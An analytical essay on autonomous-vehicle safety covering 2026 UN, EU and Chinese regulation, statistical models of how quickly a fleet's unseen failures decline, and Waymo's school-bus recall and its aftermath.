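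Engineers can also use a list written in advance to direct their search of fleet records. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) sets out 21 driving behaviours and combines each with the conditions in the ODD to produce families of test scenarios with pass and fail criteria. It proposes, as future work, labelling every stretch of a fleet's logs with the behaviour it exercises and the conditions at the time. With five kinds of weather, four of lighting and six of road, the 21 behaviours would give 2,520 combinations. An empty entry for giving way to an ambulance on a wet rural road at night would show engineers a situation that the fleet has not yet met, which no trigger could do.

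### What the law requires

The UN rules of June 2026 make some of these ideas legal duties. The rules come in two versions with the same technical requirements. One is a global technical regulation, which a UN forum established on June 24 by a consensus vote of twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU and Japan, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Countries have to write it into their own law. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from a company that sells vehicle security, says they can enforce it by approving vehicles or by letting manufacturers certify their own.

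UN Regulation No. 185 is the version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of it on July 30, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth object within six months. A UN official quoted by CTV News expected it to take effect in January 2027.

Both versions require an audited safety management system, a safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes this reporting as a regulatory feedback loop.

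The rules leave many of the numbers to manufacturers. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer would therefore propose its own limit for school buses. In countries with type approval, an authority would then judge that limit, and its quality would depend on how strict the authority was. This approach is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but the details are unfinished. The working group has already listed both in-service monitoring and the safety case as items to amend or improve, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

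The EU's existing rules are more specific. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of vehicles that drive themselves. It requires a manufacturer to notify the authorities of critical occurrences without delay, to report certain others within a month, and to show every year that its vehicles still perform as they did before they went on sale. The car's log must identify the software version running at each recorded event.

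One entry in the regulation's list of reportable occurrences comes close to describing a retrospective requirement. A manufacturer that modifies its ADS to address a newly identified and significant safety issue involving an unreasonable risk must report this within a month and describe "any previously unanticipated scenarios". Regulators could compile a list of such scenarios from these reports, but the regulation doesn't name other manufacturers among the recipients.

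The regulation also leaves room for judgement, because it defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a human-driven vehicle would pose in comparable service. A company convinced that its cars are safer than human drivers might decide not to report a new weakness until the yearly report.

The EU has also limited how many people a bad update can reach. Its small-series scheme for these vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations of a type per year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reported that an amendment removed that limit for automated valet parking on March 24, 2026. Parking is a cautious place to start because it happens at low speed in facilities that the manufacturer can specify beforehand.

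China regulates the updates themselves. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, from another law firm, explains a notice of February 2025 that mainly concerns driver assistance and sorts OTA updates into four classes:

- If an update leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged, the manufacturer files it with the authorities and can then release it.
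- If it changes those parameters, the manufacturer needs a permit before filing and releasing it.
- If it concerns automated driving functions, the manufacturer needs a permit under the rules for admitting new products.
- If it repairs a defect, the manufacturer must follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars.

Manufacturers must also report accidents that happen while driver assistance is in use. They have 48 hours to do so, or 24 if someone is hurt or killed. Their quarterly reports on lesser events include the total distance driven with the system on, which is missing from US federal crash reports.

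Officials explained the notice to carmakers in April 2025. According to a transcript described in CarSifu's *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads*, carmakers may no longer test and improve driver assistance through updates to customers' cars without approval. Taken literally, that bans an unsupervised data engine. In its public account, carried in SMM's *Automobile producers must fully conduct combined driving assistance test verification*, the ministry stressed testing, clear limits on what the software does, and planned safety responses. Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* reported that a later draft would forbid companies to release untested versions or use updates to conceal defects. A mandatory safety standard for driver assistance takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's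 *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

Requiring approval before a software fix is released leaves a dangerous fault in customers' cars while the paperwork is processed. Stopping sales doesn't help people who already own the car. The delay is worthwhile if officials or independent testers find bad updates, and much less so if they only check that the forms are complete.

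### Requirements for an open road

The main objection to writing requirements first is that nobody can write complete requirements for public roads. In May 2026, for example, UN negotiators discussed a proposal to count animals as "other road users", according to GlobalAutoRegs' session reports. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until July. Experts who had been working towards these rules for about a decade could not quickly agree on what counts as a road user, so they are unlikely to be able to list everything that can happen on a road.

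Defenders of advance requirements can reply that they don't need such a list, only limits that hold in every situation, a priority order for when rules conflict, and instructions for when the car can't interpret what it detects.

Limits are the easiest part to defend. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* mentions proposals to define acceptable driving with mathematical models of safe distance. A simple version for following another vehicle is

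gap = vt + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Here v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and b its braking deceleration. The vehicle ahead has speed u and maximum braking deceleration c. If both vehicles are doing 50 km/h, with t = 0.5 seconds, b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 19 metres. The rule applies to any type of vehicle ahead, but it assumes that the vehicle slows no faster than its brakes allow. A vehicle that hits a wall stops almost instantly, and the car would need a gap of 31 metres to avoid hitting it.

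The EU regulation requires only "appropriate distances", which an engineer can't check until somebody supplies numbers like these.

Priorities are harder to specify. The same regulation gives the protection of human life the highest priority and forbids manufacturers from prioritizing people inside the vehicle over those outside it. These provisions don't settle what a car should do at a red light with an ambulance behind it, when the regulation requires it both to respond to emergency vehicles and to obey traffic rules. But engineers can search for such conflicts at their desks before launch. A list of 40 rules contains 780 pairs, which a small team could work through. They would probably have found the ambulance conflict and, if Waymo's explanation of the school bus failures is right, the conflict that caused those too. Checking the rules three at a time would involve 9,880 combinations,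 and the team will miss some conflicts.

The reply is weakest on what a car should do when its confidence is low. Under the EU regulation, a car that reaches the edge of its ODD must slow to a stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², and stay there until its own checks or a person confirms that the cause has gone. This works only if the car detects the problem, which it won't if it has missed the rope. Stopping can also create a new hazard, as it did in the San Francisco power cut. A company could reduce the number of stops by making its software report higher confidence, so it needs one SPI for needless stops and another for failures to stop when necessary.

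A broad limit makes the company responsible for explaining an incident that nobody foresaw. Suppose the company had written, before launch, that its cars must never drive into a solid object thicker than two centimetres. If the balloon's rope was thicker than that, hitting it would have breached an existing requirement. An engineer could have established this from the documents as they stood the day before the collision, and the company could not have excused it by saying that nobody had thought of balloons.

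The two-centimetre figure would be a guess. A car that followed the rule exactly would stop for a fallen twig and drive into a thin steel cable, so the company would have to revise the figure once its cars had encountered enough of both.

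## How fast the rate of unseen failures falls

How much the loop can achieve depends on how quickly a fleet runs out of failures that its engineers haven't seen. We could easily calculate this if we knew how many kinds of failure there are and how often each occurs, but nobody knows that for public roads. Engineers have struggled with the same problem in other software for decades, and a company can estimate part of the answer from its own records using a statistical method from wartime codebreaking.

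### Two fleets that start out equal

Suppose failures come in kinds, where a kind is all the failures that one fix removes. Kind i occurs at random at a steady rate of r_i per mile, and engineers remove it completely after its first occurrence. The chance that it doesn't occur is 1 − r_i in a given mile and (1 − r_i)^t in t miles. For small r_i, the latter is almost exactly e^(−r_i t).

A kind that has not yet occurred still contributes its whole rate, r_i, and a kind that has occurred contributes nothing. On average, then, kind i contributes r_i e^(−r_i t) after t miles. Adding up all the kinds gives the expected remaining failure rate:

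R(t) = Σ r_i e^(−r_i t)

Now compare two invented fleets. Fleet A has ten kinds of failure, each occurring once per million miles. Fleet B has 1,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Both start with one failure every 100,000 miles. After 10 million miles, r_i t is 10 for every kind in fleet A and only 0.1 for every kind in fleet B:

| After 10 million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
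| Kinds fixed | 10 of 10 | about 95 of 1,000 |
| Share of the failure rate remaining | 0.005% | 90% |
| Expected miles per failure | 2.2 billion | 110,000 |

Fleet B's engineers have made nearly ten times as many fixes but have hardly improved the software. The fleet would need to drive about 69 million miles to halve the failure rate, and 460 million to cut it to 1% of its starting value. A long list of fixes is therefore poor evidence of progress. Koopman's short and long tails follow the same formula with rarer failures.

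If a fix generalises to similar failures, they count as one kind and the rate falls faster. If each fix in fleet B also removed 99 similar kinds, the 1,000 kinds would form ten groups, each occurring once per million miles, and fleet B would become fleet A. The rate falls more slowly if a network needs many examples. If engineers needed ten occurrences of a failure before they could fix it, fleet A would still have 46% of its initial failure rate after 10 million miles. Triggers help because, after a single failure, the rest of the fleet can collect similar scenes in which nothing went wrong.

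### When rarer kinds keep coming

Real software has both common and rare failures. A power law is one way to describe the mixture, with the number of kinds of failure with rates near r proportional to r^(−1−a), for some a between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, about three times as many kinds of failure occur once per 10 to 100 million miles as occur once per 1 to 10 million miles. Each further tenfold band has about three times as many kinds as the one before, without end. The total failure rate is still finite, because each band contributes only about a third as much to it as the one before.

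If c is the constant of proportionality, the sum over kinds becomes an integral over rates:

R(t) = ∫ r × c r^(−1−a) × e^(−rt) dr

Substituting u = rt moves t outside the integral and leaves a constant, which mathematicians write as Γ(1 − a):

R(t) = c Γ(1 − a) t^(a−1)

Once the fleet has driven far enough to encounter the most common kinds of failure, the remaining rate falls as 1/√t if a = 0.5, so a hundredfold increase in miles cuts it tenfold. On this curve, even with a perfect fix for every failure, Tesla's growth from 6 billion to 10 billion miles would have cut the remaining rate by only about 23%.

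Mobileye's calculation gave a slower decline for the same tail. Its β = 2 corresponds to a = 0.5 (in general, a = 1/β), but the error in its calculation fell as T^(−1/4), so a tenfold cut took 10,000 times as many training steps. That calculation assumes ordinary training, whereas the formula above assumes that engineers notice the first occurrence and fix it immediately. A data engine should lie between the two, and closer to the faster curve if its search works well.

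A growing fleet can keep meeting new kinds of failure as often as before, even while its software improves. In the model, engineers remove each kind of failure after it first occurs, so every failure is a new kind, and the number per year is R(t) multiplied by the miles driven that year. Suppose a fleet with a = 0.5 has 100 kinds of failure in its first million miles. The total grows as √t, so it reaches 200 after 4 million miles, 300 after 9 million and 400 after 16 million. If the fleet drives 1, 3, 5 and 7 million miles in successive years, it has 100 new kinds of failure every year. By the end of the fourth year, the failure rate per mile is a quarter of what it was at the end of the first, so each trip is less risky for a passenger, even though newspapers have as many new failures to report.

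If the fleet's total mileage doubles every year, the result depends on a:

| a | Effect of 100 times the miles on the remaining rate | New kinds found each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls 100-fold | the same number |
| 0.5 | falls 10-fold | 41% more than the year before |
| 0.9 | falls 1.6-fold | 87% more than the year before |

Odd incidents can therefore keep occurring steadily while the software improves quickly. Critics need to know how many miles the fleet has driven before they can conclude much from the incidents, and a company that reports a falling rate may still have an enormous number of kinds of failure left to find.

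### Evidence from older software

In 1984 Ed Adams published data on faults in IBM's mainframe software. About 2% of the faults caused most of the failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A customer with one machine could ignore such a fault, but across 5,000 machines it would appear about once a year. A large vehicle fleet would similarly encounter faults that are rare in any one vehicle.

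The power law with a = 0.5 fits part of Adams's data. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, reanalysed his tables and found that the number of faults followed r^(−1.5) at higher failure rates, which is a = 0.5, and r^(−1) at lower rates, which is a = 0. If driving failures were distributed the same way, the remaining rate would fall slowly at first, as 1/√t, and later as 1/t.

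Brady and colleagues wanted to explain why large programs so often follow the 1/t curve. On that curve, engineers must test software for at least 10,000 hours to get an average of 10,000 hours between failures. Brady and colleagues call their result a version of Murphy's law, because testing removes the smallest number of faults consistent with the tests.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, give a limit of the same form that is easy to derive. For any given t, a kind contributes most to the remaining rate when r = 1/t. A commoner kind has probably occurred already, and a rarer one adds little. At r = 1/t, the contribution r e^(−rt) equals 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. With N kinds, then,

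R(t) ≤ N/(et)

Fleet B reaches this limit exactly at 100 million miles, when it has one failure every 272,000 miles. The limit is reassuring if N is small. With 1,000 kinds of failure, a fleet that has driven 10 billion miles can expect at least 27 million miles between failures, however unevenly the rates are spread. That minimum falls to 27,000 miles if there are a million kinds.

Engineers can estimate the number of faults in an ordinary program from its length, but they have no comparable way to estimate how many kinds of failure a street can produce. A power law with a > 0 sets no limit on the number of kinds, so the rate of unseen failures can fall more slowly than under Murphy's law.

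The limit also assumes that removing one fault does not affect the others, that the pattern of use stays the same, and that engineers detect and correct every failure immediately. Retraining a network can violate the first assumption, and new roads or a new season can violate the second. Any failure that the company's search misses violates the third.

Bishop and Bloomfield instead favour a log-normal distribution for the rates, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. They cite an analysis by Mullen in which it fitted Adams's data better than a power law did. There is good reason to expect this, because a program reaches a particular line of code only after a series of branches. The chance of reaching that line is therefore a product of many smaller chances, and such products tend towards a log-normal distribution. Rare driving situations arise in a similar way. A car meets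 a worker turning a stop sign at night in heavy rain only when the roadworks, the worker, the hour and the weather coincide.

For seven IBM and Stratus software products, the spread of the log-normal, σ, was between about 2.6 and 3.5. With σ = 3, the rates of the middle two-thirds of the faults differ by a factor of up to 400, and the upper limit on the remaining rate is just over a third of N/(et). With a log-normal tail, the number of kinds of failure is finite, and the remaining rate eventually falls faster than under any power law. But log-normal and power-law curves can look alike over the range of a fleet's past failures, so a good fit to those failures doesn't show which curve the rate will follow over the next 10 billion miles.

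Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the slowdown with a military-style "command and control" system. They estimated the average time to the next failure after the 40th failure, and again at intervals up to the 130th. Over that period the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to failure grew less than fourfold, which is very close to the square-root law. This is only one program, and the average times to failure come from a fitted model, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing diminishing returns in their own work.

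### Fixes that fail or add faults

So far, every fix has been perfect. Suppose instead that each attempt removes the fault with probability q and adds b new faults on average. Engineers need 1/q attempts on average to remove a fault, and those attempts add b/q new faults. Each of the new faults needs the same treatment, so one original fault leads to a total of

1 + b/q + (b/q)² + … = 1/(1 − b/q)

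faults, provided b/q is below 1. With q = 0.8 and b = 0.1, b/q is 0.125, and the engineers end up removing 1.14 faults for every one they started with. With b = 0.9, b/q is 1.125, the sum has no finite value, and they can expect the list of faults to grow as they work through it.

Brady and colleagues mention a model in which each failure leads to a net removal of 0.85 faults. That corresponds to q − b = 0.85, for example q = 0.95 and b = 0.10. With those figures, the number of faults in conventional software falls steadily toward zero. For a neural network, b is much harder to guess, because retraining can cause regressions in unrelated situations.

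Counting faults ignores how often each one occurs, which matters especially late in the process. On the power-law curve with a = 0.5, a kind of failure that first appears after t miles has an average rate of 1/(2t). After 100 million miles, the average fix therefore removes a failure that occurs once per 200 million miles. If one fix in a thousand adds a fault that occurs once per 100,000 miles, the average fix adds one failure per 100 million miles, twice the rate it removes.

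Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that, after a long history of fixes, the next fix to some large systems is about as likely to make the software less reliable as more reliable. They also point out that most models of software reliability assume perfect fixes, and that the damage a bad fix could do has no upper limit.

A large fleet still has reason to fix rare failures, because a failure that occurs once per 200 million miles would occur 50 times over the next 10 billion miles. If the fix introduced a new fault, the fault would probably appear within a few hundred thousand miles, and the engineers could then remove it. The calculation therefore supports releasing the fix in stages.

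### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer still has to find out which of these curves applies to its own fleet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). They wanted the total probability of everything that a sample had missed. Biologists now use the same idea to decide how many more genomes to sequence. The Good-Turing estimate is surprisingly simple:

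unseen share ≈ n₁/n

Here n is the number of events in the sample, and n₁ is the number whose kind occurred exactly once.

Suppose a fleet records 400 troublesome encounters, and 120 of them belong to kinds that occurred only once. The estimate is 120/400, so about 30% of future encounters will be of kinds the company has never recorded. If the fleet has a troublesome encounter every 10,000 miles, it will meet an unrecorded kind about every 33,000 miles.

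The estimate uses kinds seen once because they are the closest available evidence about kinds not seen at all. In the model, the chance that kind i occurs exactly once in t miles is r_i t e^(−r_i t). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number seen once, which equals t × R(t). Dividing the number of kinds seen once by the miles driven therefore estimates the remaining rate, even if nobody knows how many kinds there are or how often each occurs.

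After 10 million miles, fleets A and B have each had about 100 encounters, counting repeats. Fleet A's engineers have seen each of their ten kinds about ten times, and almost certainly none just once. Fleet B's engineers have seen about 90 kinds once and only a handful of kinds more than once. The Good-Turing estimate is close to zero for fleet A and about 90% for fleet B, which agrees with the direct calculation.

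Engineers must keep counting encounters with a kind of situation after they have fixed the software to handle it. Otherwise each kind will appear only once in their records, and the estimate will always be 100%. They could leave the trigger running, so that a bicycle on a rack still counts as an encounter when the car handles it properly.

With a few hundred independent events, the estimate of the unseen share is fairly accurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at just over 0.6/n, so with 400 events the typical error is about four percentage points in the worst case. The true unseen share is also unlikely to be far above its expected value by chance. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) puts the probability of a ten-point excess after 400 events at less than 2%.

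However, fleet events are often not independent. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark traffic lights in a day. Counting each crossing separately would add thousands to n and nothing to n₁, so the unseen share would appear to fall sharply. Engineers should probably count the power cut as one event.

Engineers also have to decide when two events are of the same kind. If they file a bicycle under a tarpaulin separately from a bare one, and then divide both by weather and time of day, nearly every event will be unique and the unseen share will approach 100%. Filing everything under "unusual object" would bring it close to zero, so a company without a rule for grouping events could get almost any answer it liked. Based on the model, a sensible rule is to group two events together if one fix handles both. Engineers can test this by training the software on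 one event and checking whether it handles the other.

The estimate has nothing to say about severity, and it covers only events that the company's search can find.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from conditions with no examples to conditions with fewer than some minimum number. It applies the method to edge sensing, in which small devices interpret their own sensor data, and connects the result to when a system should decline to answer. The extension would suit driving well, because a network may need 50 examples of a situation rather than one. A company could take the 2,520 combinations of driving behaviour and conditions in the earlier example and estimate how much of its driving falls into combinations with fewer than 50 examples. It could publish that figure, along with n₁ and the rule for sorting events, without releasing any recordings.

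### Miles without a failure

A developer may prefer to skip the estimates and simply drive until the record is convincing. The best-known calculation of how long this takes comes from two researchers at RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*. If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any given mile, its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, a developer needs a clean run so long that a car with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

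(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

The 3/N rule comes from this equation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting F to 0.0000000109 gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 200 miles a day, would take about 15 months, so the distance is less daunting than when Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles.

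A single death raises the distance the developer needs to make the same claim from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 578 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes, and criticises RAND and others for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism applies only to RAND's larger estimates, because the 275 million figure doesn't use that approximation.

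Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which a developer would observe about 96 deaths. Showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles. The same test takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes, because both are much more common than deaths. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles, which is enough for the injury test but not for the 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well.

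Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. If an observer knows nothing else about the system, the chance of a further t miles without a failure, after s miles without one, is

s/(s + t)

A million clean miles therefore gives only even odds of another million. For a 95% chance of another million, the developer needs 19 million. Critical aircraft systems were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and by this formula a billion clean hours would give even odds of another billion.

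The observer usually knows something else, such as how the engineers designed the system or how similar ones have performed. But most of the observer's confidence then has to come from that knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer who has tested a system for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds that it will run for a million without failure, must essentially have believed in those odds before testing it.

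Failures of driving software can be treated as random because the road never supplies identical inputs. Some engineers dislike applying probability to software at all, since a program given identical inputs will normally do the same thing every time, but practical doubts about the numbers are harder to dismiss. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but accepts that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

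### Miles driven on old software

These totals assume that the fleet drove every mile with the same software. If the fleet of 3,000 robotaxis gets a new version every month, each version drives only about 18 million miles. A month with no deaths would show, with 95% confidence, only that the version's death rate was below one per 6 million miles, a limit about 15 times the human rate of about one per 92 million.

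Koopman's warning that an update may invalidate earlier experience is correct, but discarding all the old miles would be wasteful. The rate of any failure is the product of two numbers:

failure rate = how often the situation occurs × how often the software fails in it

An update changes only how likely the software is to fail in a given situation. If the old version met a loading school bus once every 5,000 miles (an invented figure), the new version will meet them about as often on the same routes. Miles driven with the old version therefore remain good evidence of what vehicles encounter on the road, including for the Good-Turing estimate of how many situations the company has never recorded. Engineers can then measure the new version's failure rate by testing it on recorded and simulated encounters with school buses.

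Developers can test an update only in situations they know about, so the new version may have faults in other situations that the old one lacked. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development process by its past successes, which also applies to updates. After n successes in n attempts, and with no other information, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, if a company's last 50 updates added no serious fault, the chance that the next one does is 1/52, or 1.9%. The chance that at least one of the next 12 does is 19%.

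Suppose the new version then drives 3 million miles without trouble. If the suspected fault would occur once per million miles, the chance that it is present falls from 1.9% to 0.1%. If it would occur once per 100 million miles, the chance falls only from 1.92% to 1.87%. The developer can therefore use miles driven by earlier versions to support a claim about frequent faults after a short period of confirmation, but for rare faults it is relying almost entirely on the belief that its updates are safe.

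The first number in the product changes when a fleet moves to a new city. Bishop and Bloomfield ran a program of about 10,000 lines, written for the European Space Agency, with two different patterns of input. Individual blocks of code ran up to ten times more or less often under one pattern than under the other, but the overall spread of rates barely changed. A new city could likewise have a tail of the same shape but different common situations. Similarly, Brady and colleagues observed that when one team of software testers reached the point of diminishing returns and passed the program to another, the new team often found important faults quite quickly.

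Littlewood and Strigini think a series of small improvements can build justified trust, but only if the parts of the system interact in simple and well-understood ways. A neural network that turns camera images into steering falls far short of that condition. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety monitors as independent as possible from the main controls. Similarly, under British nuclear guidance at the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have separate protection. Waymo's separate system for checking the driving network's proposed paths could serve as such a monitor. If Waymo retrains the network but leaves the checking system and its inputs unchanged, the checking system's record of blocking dangerous paths is still valid evidence, at least for the kinds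 of path that the new network is likely to propose.

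## Whether fixes hold

Every estimate of how fast a fleet improves depends on how often fixes work, but companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to calculate this. Waymo's recall reports are the best public evidence because each describes a remedy that anyone can compare with the cars' later behavior. Three of these reports concern school buses, freeway construction zones, and flooded roads.

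### School buses

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem began with a software release on August 20, 2025, that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. This fits some of the six Atlanta videos that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) described, in which cars slowed or briefly stopped and then continued.

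By this account the defect was a regression, since the cars had previously had the feature for clearing the way without it causing this behaviour. Clearing the way could already conflict with staying stopped, but it seldom did before the new predictions were introduced.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. The first known event was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and carried on before the bus had folded its stop arm. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the same date for the Atlanta case in which a car drove around the front of a bus, but that car stopped first, so these may be two events. In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses, which implies that the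 cars had passed some buses before the rise. A safety committee approved a hotfix on October 30, and Waymo sent it out in stages between November 5 and November 17.

The remedy added one requirement, that a car must stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out, even when it would otherwise move to clear the way. Like the requirement for the ambulance at the red light, this retrospective requirement ranked two existing rules.

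Waymo had not yet filed a recall when the hotfix reached the last car. A week later, on November 24, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses. Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, quoted the company as believing that its updates had "meaningfully improved performance". This is a weaker claim than saying that the cars now stayed behind school buses, which would have been false.

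### Violations before and after the hotfix

Austin's school district has published the most useful count of violations. It has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that a contractor's staff filter the footage, and the district's police then decide whether to cite the vehicle's owner. A violation can therefore enter the count days after it happened.

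Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a November 20 letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five of them came after November 5, when Waymo told the district that updates were in place. But the hotfix only began to reach cars that day, so cars with the old software may account for some or all of the five. By mid-January the total was 24.

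| Violations in Austin | Number | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to Waymo's message of November 5 | 14 | before the hotfix |
| After that message, counted by November 20 | 5 | old or new |
| Added to the count by mid-January | 5 | mostly or entirely new |

At least three incidents came after the hotfix. On December 19, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus, according to Education Week (2026). The others were on January 12 and January 14. The hotfix therefore did not end the violations, though it may have made them rarer. The first 19 occurred over about 13 weeks, or roughly 1.5 a week. If there were six weeks of school between the letter and mid-January, the old rate would have produced about nine more violations, but the district counted five. Even if the rate had not changed, five or fewer would occur by chance about one time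 in eight, so there are too few incidents to tell whether the hotfix helped.

In early December the district let Waymo test two cars for four hours around seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed the session. Koopman quotes Waymo as saying it collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" during the session, and counts at least two failed attempts at a fix.

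Engineers collect light patterns when a car has trouble telling whether a bus's signals are on, so their collection here suggests that this problem remained. A rule that ranks staying stopped above clearing the way does not help when the car misreads the signals as off.

### The remote assistant's answer

The NTSB's account of January 12, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), supports that suspicion. A bus had stopped for students just before 8 a.m., in clear weather, on an undivided Austin street with two lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

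The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

Five other vehicles broke the same law at the same bus, and the Waymo car was the only one the NTSB describes as stopping first. It would look rather good in a comparison with human drivers. Education Week cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. But the information the car needed was in view of its cameras, and it reversed a correct decision because someone in another state gave it a wrong answer.

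The hotfix could have worked perfectly that morning, because nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved to clear the way for anybody. It moved because its software accepted that the signals were off. In the previous section's model, two failures are of the same kind if one fix removes both. By that definition this failure, though it would look the same to a child at the kerb, was of a different kind from the one the hotfix addressed.

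The system had no requirement specifying when a remote assistant's answer may release a stopped car. Engineers could require two assistants to agree, or forbid any answer from overruling a stop arm that the car's own sensors detect. Without such a rule, human error limits how good the system can become. Suppose assistants handle questions about one loading bus in ten and answer one such question in 200 wrongly (invented figures). The fleet will then pass one loading bus in 2,000, even if its software never makes a mistake.

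On December 3, less than six weeks before the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In it, the agency asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the car or an assistant uses to decide that the car may proceed.

### A count without a rate

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the incidents that followed the remedy. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found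 the remedy inadequate.

NHTSA's reason was that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. This is a count rather than a rate, so it is less damning than it sounds. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency marked the totals as confidential.

The faulty release was in general use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November, and the year after the remedy had perhaps 35 weeks of school. If the cars had passed buses equally often in every school week, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the remedy. A majority of 60% would mean that the weekly number had fallen by about 61%, while 90% would mean that it had more than doubled. The fleet also grew over the year, so the trend per mile was better than the trend per week, and better monitoring or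 more attentive school districts may have uncovered more incidents.

Even with this calculation, the remedy doesn't count as a complete fix, which would have left no incidents of that kind after November 17, whatever the mileage.

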